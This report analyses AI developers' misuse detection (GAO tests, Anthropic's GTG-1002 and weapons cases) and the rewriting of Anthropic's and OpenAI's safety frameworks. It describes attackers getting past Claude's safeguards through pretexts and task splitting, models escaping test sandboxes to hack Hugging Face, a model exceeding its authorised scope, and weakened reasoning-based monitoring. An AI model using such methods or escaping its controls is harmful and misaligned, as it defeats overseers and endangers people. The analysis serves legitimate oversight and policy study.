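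Covert testing also avoids some disputes about the setup. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes how the two companies tested each other's models by agreement in 2025. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 readily cooperated with simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks. Both companies warned that these artificial tests might not reflect real use, and Anthropic acknowledged that its setup might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models. GAO's investigators used the same consumer products as everyone else, so the companies could not make that objection to its tests.

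The results of an arranged test may also never become public. In October 2024, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems at an exercise run by a US government standards agency and attended by company representatives. The agency never published the results, reportedly to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. GAO staff also argued about whether to publish their findings, but Walsh told Cybernews that staying silent would have been like "putting your head in the sand".

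The main disadvantage of GAO's secrecy is that it can delay repairs. GAO shared its findings with companies that asked for them, but Anthropic wrote in October, about six months after the tests, that it could not verify the findings and needed more detail to reproduce them. OpenAI replayed the requests sent to ChatGPT, so it evidently had them, and it is unclear why Anthropic could not do the same. GAO could keep its tests covert and still speed up repairs by giving each company the transcripts from its chatbot in confidence as soon as testing ends.

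Withholding the prompts is sensible because publishing them could help an attacker, but that reason makes it harder to justify withholding the platforms' names. Although GAO was right that one test of each platform could not support a ranking, customers need the names to tell which company suspended the account, which two removed text and which apparently did neither. Hassan plans hearings on AI safety and is considering stricter testing requirements, but testing only before release would not show how a company treats a customer who keeps asking after a refusal.

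## Misuse of Claude found by Anthropic after the event

When GAO tested four chatbots, only one company suspended an investigator's account, and it did so after the tests were over. Developers expect to catch some misuse only after it has happened. Their staff and software review stored conversations, search for patterns across accounts and ban the people responsible. This can expose misuse that isn't evident from any single request, although by then the model has already helped the user.

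Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* divides the response to misuse into six steps. Anthropic detects suspicious activity through its own tools and staff, tips from partners, or public sources. Investigators then establish what the person was doing and, if they can, who it was. Anthropic bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its safeguards, and shares them with governments, other companies and the public "when relevant". *Threat Intelligence* sets no deadline for any of these steps and no target for how much misuse Anthropic will find.

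*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a Chinese app studio that had Claude play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps in April 2026. These personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-playing service, so the fraud was not visible in any single conversation.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

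In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by incorrectly stating that the group breached at least 30 organisations, which is roughly the number it targeted.

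The attackers had built a program that split each intrusion into small jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. Claude looked for weaknesses, exploited them, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. In a shorter announcement with the same title, Anthropic makes the broader claim that AI performed 80–90% "of the campaign". Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the framework, which people did. Claude's share of the whole effort was therefore presumably lower. Klein still thought that without Claude, the attackers would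 have needed a team of about ten.

Claude also sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

Anthropic's usage policy already prohibited this kind of hacking. The attackers got around Claude's training by telling it that it was helping a legitimate security firm test its defences. They also gave it tasks "each of which appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". Security firms scan networks and check whether passwords work too, but with the owner's permission, and the request alone doesn't show whether the owner has given it. A classifier strict enough to block every such request would also block much defensive work, as Fable 5's users later found.

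Anthropic did not say when the attack began, so nobody outside the company can say how long detection took. It wrote that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, but the group had already launched its campaign unnoticed. Klein said the hackers kept office hours, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. That suggests weeks of activity, though some of it may have come after detection, when Anthropic spent ten days investigating and banned accounts as it found them. If the volume of requests led to detection, a group that sent them more slowly might have gone unnoticed for longer.

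### Doubts about the evidence

Most critics complained that Anthropic had published no *indicators of compromise*, the traces of an attack that other organisations can look for in their own systems. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* notes that investigators usually include them. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing tools could already detect the techniques. *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) adds that Anthropic did not answer BleepingComputer's requests for technical information.

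Klein replied that Anthropic had privately shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This fairly answers the charge that defenders got nothing, but it doesn't help anyone else verify the story, and neither CyberScoop nor BleepingComputer quotes a recipient who confirmed it. The day after publishing its announcement, Anthropic also had to correct its claim of "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

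Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks. But she pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, or how often people had to intervene. Without that information, readers can learn little about uplift from the 80–90% figure.

TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubted that the attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. Later evidence, which also comes from Anthropic, makes the attackers' success somewhat easier to believe. In a 2026 case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user, but Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent when the user split the work into smaller pieces.

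Others questioned the motives of the attackers or of Anthropic. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese spies would use an American model whose owner was likely to notice them, and suspected they wanted attention. They may have found Claude more useful than the alternatives. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". Anthropic does have an interest in drawing attention to the dangers of AI, which is a good reason to ask for more evidence but doesn't make its account false.

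Anthropic was more open in its 2026 report, which includes domain names and network addresses for some operations. Some of its findings also match outside work. For example, Microsoft had already described the method that one group of suspected Russian spies used to attack hotel guests.

### Five biological cases

Anthropic released that report on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not a representative sample.

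Five of the cases involve biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries, and did not claim that any researcher intended harm. In all five, the users were in places where Anthropic does not offer its service or had used intermediaries that hid their location.

| Research | What the safeguards did | How long it went on |
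|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Blocked a grant application in May 2026, but Claude later helped edit related work | Continued after a ban in May |
| Avian influenza | Blocked such work on stronger models but not on the weakest ones | Several weeks |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Did not block a grant application | About an hour |
| Venom peptides | Largely did not intervene | Not stated; banned in May |
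| Toxin redesign | Largely did not intervene | Not stated; banned in May |

The usage policy was less useful here than it had been against GTG-1002. In these cases, Anthropic names only its Supported Regions Policy, which restricts where people may use Claude, and cites no rule that the research itself broke. A scientist doing the venom research in a country that Anthropic serves might therefore have broken no rule.

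This is partly because the same knowledge can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic designed its biological classifier to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The venom and toxin researchers were professionals working on new compounds, mostly with stated medical aims, so the classifier worked as intended when it let their requests through.

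In the influenza case, Anthropic argues that its safeguards succeeded by pushing the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are too weak to do expert biology. It estimates that they mainly provided clerical help with data analysis and study design. That seems plausible, but the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with these models while planning work on a potential pandemic virus, and only Anthropic has seen those messages. The smallpox-family case is harder to call a success because Claude Opus 5, a far more capable model, drafted the entire application, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The classifier did not intervene because the stated purpose was to weaken a virus, although Anthropic acknowledges that the same findings could help someone strengthen one.

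Anthropic concluded that classifiers can't reliably identify a scientist's intentions, and that it can safely offer advanced biological capabilities only to verified users. It had also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Six conventional weapons cases

Another six cases in the report involve conventional weapons. In four, people used Claude to develop weapons software or designs, and in the other two they used it for procurement or intelligence gathering.

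| Activity | What the safeguards did | How long it went on |
|---|---|---|
| Guided rockets and missiles, Yemen | Blocked many requests but not all | Not stated |
| Anti-torpedo system, China | No block reported | Not stated |
| Drone swarm, Russia | No block reported | From mid-May 2026, so at most three and a half months |
| Electronic warfare, China | Flagged some content; no block reported | Not stated; 12 versions of the software |
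| Buying restricted goods, Russia | No block reported | Not stated |
| Intelligence on microwave weapons, China | No block reported | Not stated; dozens of sessions |

Anthropic's usage policy clearly prohibited the four development projects, because it bans weapons design and development. The rule existed before Anthropic had adequate means to enforce it. Anthropic wrote that it had "recently launched" classifiers to better detect and block work on weapons and high-yield explosives. xAI did roughly the reverse with Grok, blocking undressing requests months before its policy expressly banned them.

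In the Yemen case, the users split their work across sessions so that no single session revealed the work's purpose, much as GTG-1002 had done. They test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours they asked Claude why. Anthropic did not identify the users, but the context makes clear that they were Houthis, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic banned their accounts, but by then they had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

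The Russian buyer was even harder to detect from individual requests, because asking for price quotes and drafting tender documents are routine office work. But the buyer also used Claude to write briefings to a director, which described the plan as a way around European trade controls. Anthropic could recognise the purpose only by reading the briefings and the routine requests together.

### What happens after a ban

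A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban did not stop the finished system, which runs on local computers with a different AI model.

Banned users also return. The operator of the platform behind the chikungunya case regained access within days of the ban and was soon using ordinary subscriptions under new identities. When Claude would refuse a question, the platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the routing code because the operator presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

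Some of the platform's users also reached Claude through partners with zero data retention, which means Anthropic does not store the conversations. Anthropic can still run a classifier on these requests, but it can't read them later. It now considers some data retention necessary for offering advanced biological capabilities safely. Businesses value zero retention because it protects confidential information, so improving detection this way would reduce their privacy.

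If users can move between companies, each company's ban is more effective when the others know about it. OpenAI told Anthropic about a banned user who had returned to its platform, and the tip led Anthropic to a political campaign in Kenya that was using Claude to write batches of 50 posts disguised as spontaneous public opinion. Anthropic also told other developers about the dating-app studio, which used several companies' models for different tasks. According to Axios, Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's frontier red team, told US lawmakers that companies needed "good and quick and sensitive channels" for this kind of information.

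Sharing could also get an innocent customer banned everywhere if a company passes on a mistaken suspicion, and the customer might never learn why. Biologists face a particular risk because their legitimate work can look suspicious. Anthropic does not explain in its report how someone could contest a finding it has shared.

### What the number of bans can't show

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated safeguards and investigations. People used about 560 of these accounts (67.3%) to create hacking tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The total number of accounts misused for hacking is unknown because nobody can count the ones Anthropic missed.

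The number of bans is a product:

bans = misused accounts × share detected

A rise in bans can therefore mean more misuse, better detection or both.

| Invented scenario | Misused accounts | Share detected | Bans | Missed accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 500 |
| Second year, more misuse | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Second year, better detection | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 0 |
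| Second year, more misuse and worse detection | 4,000 | 25% | 1,000 | 3,000 |

The company would report the same doubling of bans in all three versions of the second year, even though the number of missed accounts ranges from none to 3,000. The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of people. For example, one person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news.

*Time to detection* would show how much help people get before a developer stops them. It should be measured from the first prohibited request to the first alert, with a separate figure for the time until the last ban. Anthropic's report sometimes provides only enough information for a rough minimum. For example, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites, which were posting near-identical articles on 11 September 2025. Anthropic disrupted every case in the report in December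 2025 or later, so the operation lasted at least another eleven weeks. It published at least 8,913 articles. Anthropic says it disrupted the network "early", before it built a real audience. Even a precise average would make detection look faster than it is, because it would leave out everyone who was never caught.

The *share found by outsiders* would give some idea of what a developer misses. Anthropic explains how it found each of the nine influence operations in its report, and two of them (22%) came from outside tips. The share of outsider-reported accounts that the developer already knew about would be more useful. Suppose outsiders report 40 accounts, and the developer had already found 30 of them. If the two groups search independently, the developer is finding about 75% of misuse, so 500 bans would imply about 667 misused accounts. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same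 way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

The estimate would work better for propaganda, which has to appear in public where journalists and researchers can find it, than for a biologist's private conversations, which leave no public evidence. It will also be too optimistic if outsiders and the developer tend to notice the same careless users.

A developer could show whether its bans work by reporting how many banned users it caught again within, say, 90 days, and how long they had been back before it found them. A low number could mean either that banned users stayed away or that they returned unnoticed.

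Anthropic's 2026 report gives no totals for any of these three measures. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report but has not committed to including even the number of accounts it bans. It is unclear whether any other developer publishes such figures. Anthropic could probably calculate time to detection for most of its 832 banned accounts, since it has summarised what each account did.

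## Anthropic and OpenAI rewrite their own safety frameworks

Developers can also change a safety promise before they have to keep it. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell short, and OpenAI announced it was rewriting the framework it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on if-then commitments, including a promise to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, drops that promise. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's tracking of company policies, calls this the most important of several recent retreats.

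Anthropic replaced the pledge mainly with promises about process, not results. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the company's models.

A pause remains possible, but under narrower conditions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Only one company can be ahead, so if every developer adopted this condition, at most one would have to pause, and in a close race none would. Outsiders also can't easily check whether the condition applies, because a company's lead depends partly on models it has not released.

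Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". If a careful company stops and a careless one overtakes it, the world may be no safer. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, worried more about its effect on judgement inside Anthropic. Crossing a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown, and he said this possibility created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

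Karnofsky's argument is serious, because people who face a severe penalty have a strong reason to conclude that they haven't triggered it. But it supports having someone else do the measurement at least as well as it supports removing the penalty, because an independent evaluator would lose no sales by reporting that a model had crossed a threshold.

Gallagher agrees with Anthropic about the pressure. She argues that the policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, and she wants independent bodies to write the standards, as they do in financial accounting. She quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns.

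Anthropic has since slowed down even though no pledge required it to. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. OpenAI also paused some of its training. These pauses weaken the claim that no company can slow down alone, but they lasted only weeks, whereas the old pledge could have required Anthropic to stop for as long as its safeguards were inadequate. It is unclear whether Anthropic has changed the conditions for a pause since version 3.0.

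Both companies also keep a separate framework for legal purposes. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before a California law on such documents took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk tiers. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May and said that its Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI acknowledges in the new framework that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so anyone checking a promise needs to know which document it comes from.

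### OpenAI replaces its "medium" rule

OpenAI (2023) introduced the Preparedness Framework as "a living document". Under this first version, the company scored each risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after adding safeguards. The score with safeguards determined whether OpenAI could release a model. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* restated this rule in February 2025, and version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) replaced it two months later.

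| | First framework, as restated in February 2025 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Only if the score with safeguards is "medium" or below | A model with High capability may go out once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Further development | Only if the score with safeguards is "high" or below | If a model has Critical capability, halt until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards and security controls |
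| Evidence about safeguards | A second risk score, with safeguards on | A report on how well each safeguard works |
| Persuasion | One of the risks scored | Outside the framework |

OpenAI had a good technical reason for part of this change. It called rerunning capability tests on a model with safeguards "flawed". A model that refuses the test questions scores low even if a simple jailbreak would restore the dangerous ability, so the old rule could have passed a poorly protected model.

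But OpenAI also gave up a fixed limit on release and now relies on its own judgement of whether the safeguards are sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose members OpenAI's leaders appoint, makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a deputy then decides, and may do so without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

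OpenAI's explanation for removing "low" and "medium" is less convincing. It wrote in the change log that those levels "were not operationally involved" in its work, by which it may have meant that neither triggered any extra safeguards. But in February, in a progress report for an international summit in Paris, it had given "medium" as the highest score at which it could release a model.

The removal of persuasion drew more attention at the time, including from Goldman and Kahn (2025) in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Version 2 covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet its criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found this unconvincing and pointed to the old Critical threshold, which described a model that could persuade almost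 anyone to act. Such a model could plausibly cause harm on that scale.

Version 2 also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay stricter than the rival.

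These conditions are demanding, but rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions when none of them are met. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. A rival's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's own safeguards look sufficient without any announcement.

A company can also change what a rule means in practice without editing it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. Version 2 requires protections against *misalignment* (harmful behaviour that comes from the model itself) before large-scale internal use of such a model. Gallagher reports that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and held that the requirement applied only if the model could also act independently over long periods. OpenAI said it had no robust way to test for that ability.

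This reading has some support in the text, because OpenAI mentions long-range autonomy when it describes the risk, but the requirement itself contains no such condition. Elsewhere in version 2, OpenAI requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model with High capabilities. Under OpenAI's reading, a protection would also be required only after a test that the company could not reliably perform.

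### What the Hugging Face incident exposed

Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters* recounts that in July 2026, models escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The failure happened during OpenAI's internal testing and did not involve a customer misusing a product.

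OpenAI had foreseen something like this, warning in version 2 of its framework that a model able to bypass sandboxing (running software in a sealed-off environment) could undermine the company's control over every other risk. But it required protections against misalignment in High-rated models only when they were deployed internally at large scale, and it is unclear whether a test counts as deployment. OpenAI also required security controls during the development of High-rated models, but designed them mainly to stop attackers rather than to contain the model.

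The framework also made testing more dangerous in one respect. OpenAI told its evaluators to use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals hide what a model can do. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but it leaves only isolation and monitoring to prevent harm. OpenAI had underestimated the model that escaped, so it was not monitoring that model. The definition of severe harm was another gap, since its threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage is far above what a break-in at one company would normally cause.

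Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the breach made OpenAI realise its safety assumptions had been too weak. On 18 August the company announced it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said it was tightening its measures both because of the breach and because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first defined in 2023.

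OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework as of early December 2026. The latest known version is Version 2, dated 15 April 2025.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model not involved in the Hugging Face incident. This was the first real test of what OpenAI would do at that level. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help.

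| What OpenAI wrote in version 2 | What it did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| It would start work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold | Tightened security and monitoring before it made a final rating |
| It expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical | Announced a rewrite on 18 August and rated Astra Critical on 1 September, with no new version known |
| It would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable standards | Paused work that fell short of its new security requirements and let other work continue |
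| It would sufficiently minimise the risk before release | Released Astra on 3 September with limits on its cybersecurity abilities |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the first restrictions, including isolated test environments and stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that many workloads stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, but that some Astra training and tests already met the new standards.

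EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Sam Altman presented the pause as keeping a commitment to intervene when capabilities outpaced safety. That seems a fair description of the company's general approach. It is harder to say whether OpenAI also followed the specific rule about halting development.

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, four days before it formally rated Astra Critical. The company can argue that the rule did not apply until that rating, and that by then its new requirements supplied the missing standard. But version 2 sets out security controls and example safeguards only for High-rated models. Without a published standard for Critical models, outsiders can't tell whether the work that continued met it.

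Taken literally, the rule also lets OpenAI resume development once it has specified a standard, even if it has not yet met that standard. OpenAI probably did not intend this, because version 2 elsewhere requires sufficient safeguards during the development of a Critical model.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), said that access began with a limited set of organisations and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. OpenAI restricted Astra's cybersecurity abilities and judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, so by its own assessment it complied with version 2. Under the original rule, OpenAI would have had to show that safeguards lowered Astra's score by two levels, from critical to medium, and nobody outside the company can say whether Astra would have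 passed.

InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that Astra's system card reports a substantial decline in how well people can monitor the model through its written reasoning. OpenAI had expanded its monitoring that summer, using considerable computing power. The decline makes the decision to release Astra harder to defend because it weakens one of the main safeguards OpenAI was relying on, although monitors can also examine the model's actions.

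### GPT-6.1 Astra and safety cases for training

OpenAI made the opposite decision about Astra's successor. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company abandoned a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited the model as one the company had held back because meeting its safety standards would take more time.

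OpenAI had something to lose by giving up a planned release, so the decision is better evidence of caution than any wording in a framework. It also shows that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a model because it is misaligned, not only because people could misuse it. But it is unclear which standard GPT-6.1 Astra failed, or how narrowly the model released in September had passed it.

OpenAI tightened its isolation after July, but another escape followed on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

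Eight days after the escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This rule would fill the gap in version 2. Clymer and colleagues wrote their safety case to justify releasing a product, but OpenAI would apply the idea during training, when a model has no customers but can already cause harm.

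OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It was still working on a framework to codify the practice. By November, it listed safety cases among its new processes and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

The November post covers more stages of development than version 2 but gives the Safety Advisory Group a less certain role. OpenAI wrote that the group "may" review the company's determinations, whereas version 2 makes the group responsible for reviewing every deployment in scope. The two statements are compatible if the old duty still applies to deployments, but confirming that requires the new framework.

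### Former employees' criticism and the replies

David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, including Astra's, has since resigned in protest. In an essay quoted by thezvi, he wrote that in three and a half years he never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wants AI companies to use layers of redundancy and plan slowly and carefully, so that one human error can't lead to disaster.

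Robinson argues that better rules alone will not be enough, and that companies also need a different culture and new science to ensure that more capable models make safe choices when nobody is watching. His view is worth taking seriously because he helped write the rules and saw how the company applied them. It also fits the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI had identified the danger in writing but had not protected its tests against it.

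Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct". He said that practices that had worked for models a year earlier were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, regretted promoting "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing models step by step and learning from their use. He objected to shipping flaws that a company already knows about, because this speeds up releases but not learning. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that iterative deployment was a massive success, because if further scaling is too dangerous, the industry will have learned that by releasing models. Brundage answered that people mean many different things by the term, and that he regretted the licence it gave to sloppiness. Achiam and roon were giving personal opinions.

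According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains. In February 2025, the company had described the team as part of the structure for keeping its commitments. Version 2 of its framework gives the formal duties to the advisory group and the company's leaders, so OpenAI could dissolve the team without clearly violating it.

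### How outsiders could tell why a promise changed

A company may amend a promise because it has learned something new, as OpenAI did when it tightened its testing rules after a test went wrong. It may also find that a rule doesn't work, which is why OpenAI stopped rerunning capability tests on models with safeguards. An honest fix for such a rule should protect the public at least as well as the old rule did, and the company should be able to explain how.

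Competition makes a company more likely to weaken a promise, often when it is about to have to keep it. Kaplan openly cited competition as a reason. OpenAI made a related argument on 30 November, saying that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards. InfoCom reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common rules requiring every company to prove its safeguards adequate before its models passed a set level of capability.

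Common rules would remove much of the competitive pressure, but OpenAI did not say how anyone would enforce them. It proposed basing the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

Even without common rules, outsiders could judge a company's motives better if it announced changes to its safety framework in advance and published a draft. They could then check whether a weaker rule was due to take effect just before the release of a model that needed it. OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its framework, but did not say what the new text would be. About two weeks later it released Astra under the existing framework, which Constantin reported OpenAI had already said no longer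 fitted its systems.

A marked-up comparison of the old and new texts would help too. OpenAI published a change log with version 2, but a company chooses what to emphasise in its own summary, and OpenAI described its approach to rivals' releases as a clarification. Reporters have made mistakes about the changes. Financial Express wrote that OpenAI added the High and Critical levels in 2025, but OpenAI had kept those two and removed the lower ones. Help Net Security still listed persuasion as part of the framework in August 2026.

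Software can find changes in wording, but someone who understands the policy still has to read the comparison to judge whether they matter. In August the tracking site ConductAtlas (2026) recorded an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but only a featured article on the web page had changed.

An independent approver would test the company's explanation before the change took effect. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews amendments to the framework and the chief executive decides on them, though the board can reverse the decision. An approver from outside the company could have asked why OpenAI described "medium" as irrelevant two months after calling it the limit for release.

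A delay would do the most to prevent changes made under competitive pressure. If a company had to wait six months before weakening a rule, and had to apply the old rule to any model already in training, it could not remove a safeguard just as a model was about to require it. Anthropic may have done this with its standard for protecting model weights, according to the AI Lab Watch post. Stricter rules could apply immediately. The company would sometimes have to keep a bad rule for six months, so an independent approver might need the power to waive the delay when the evidence was strong.

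## Laws that hold developers to their published statements

When safety frameworks were purely voluntary, a developer that broke its own framework risked little beyond its reputation. That began to change in January 2026, when California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect. The law requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, and they can face penalties if they don't follow it. In November the state sued OpenAI over its safety statements, but based the case mainly on older and broader laws.

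### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on *large frontier developers*, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must write, publish and comply with a framework on ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using models inside the company. They only have to describe their approach to each topic, and SB 53 does not specify how low the thresholds should be or how strong the safeguards should be.

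The framework also need only cover catastrophic risks, which are foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. People approved the most important steps in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, so even a far more destructive version of it might not qualify as a catastrophic risk.

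Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead about whether they follow their frameworks. Both bans exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on a new model | All frontier developers; large ones must add their risk assessments | At or before release |
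| Publish a materially changed framework, with a justification | Large developers | Within 30 days |
| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report a critical safety incident to the state | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery |
| Warn the authorities if an incident threatens life or serious injury | All frontier developers | 24 hours after discovery |

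The 30-day rule does not require advance notice. A company could weaken its framework, release a model under the new version the same day and explain the change a month later.

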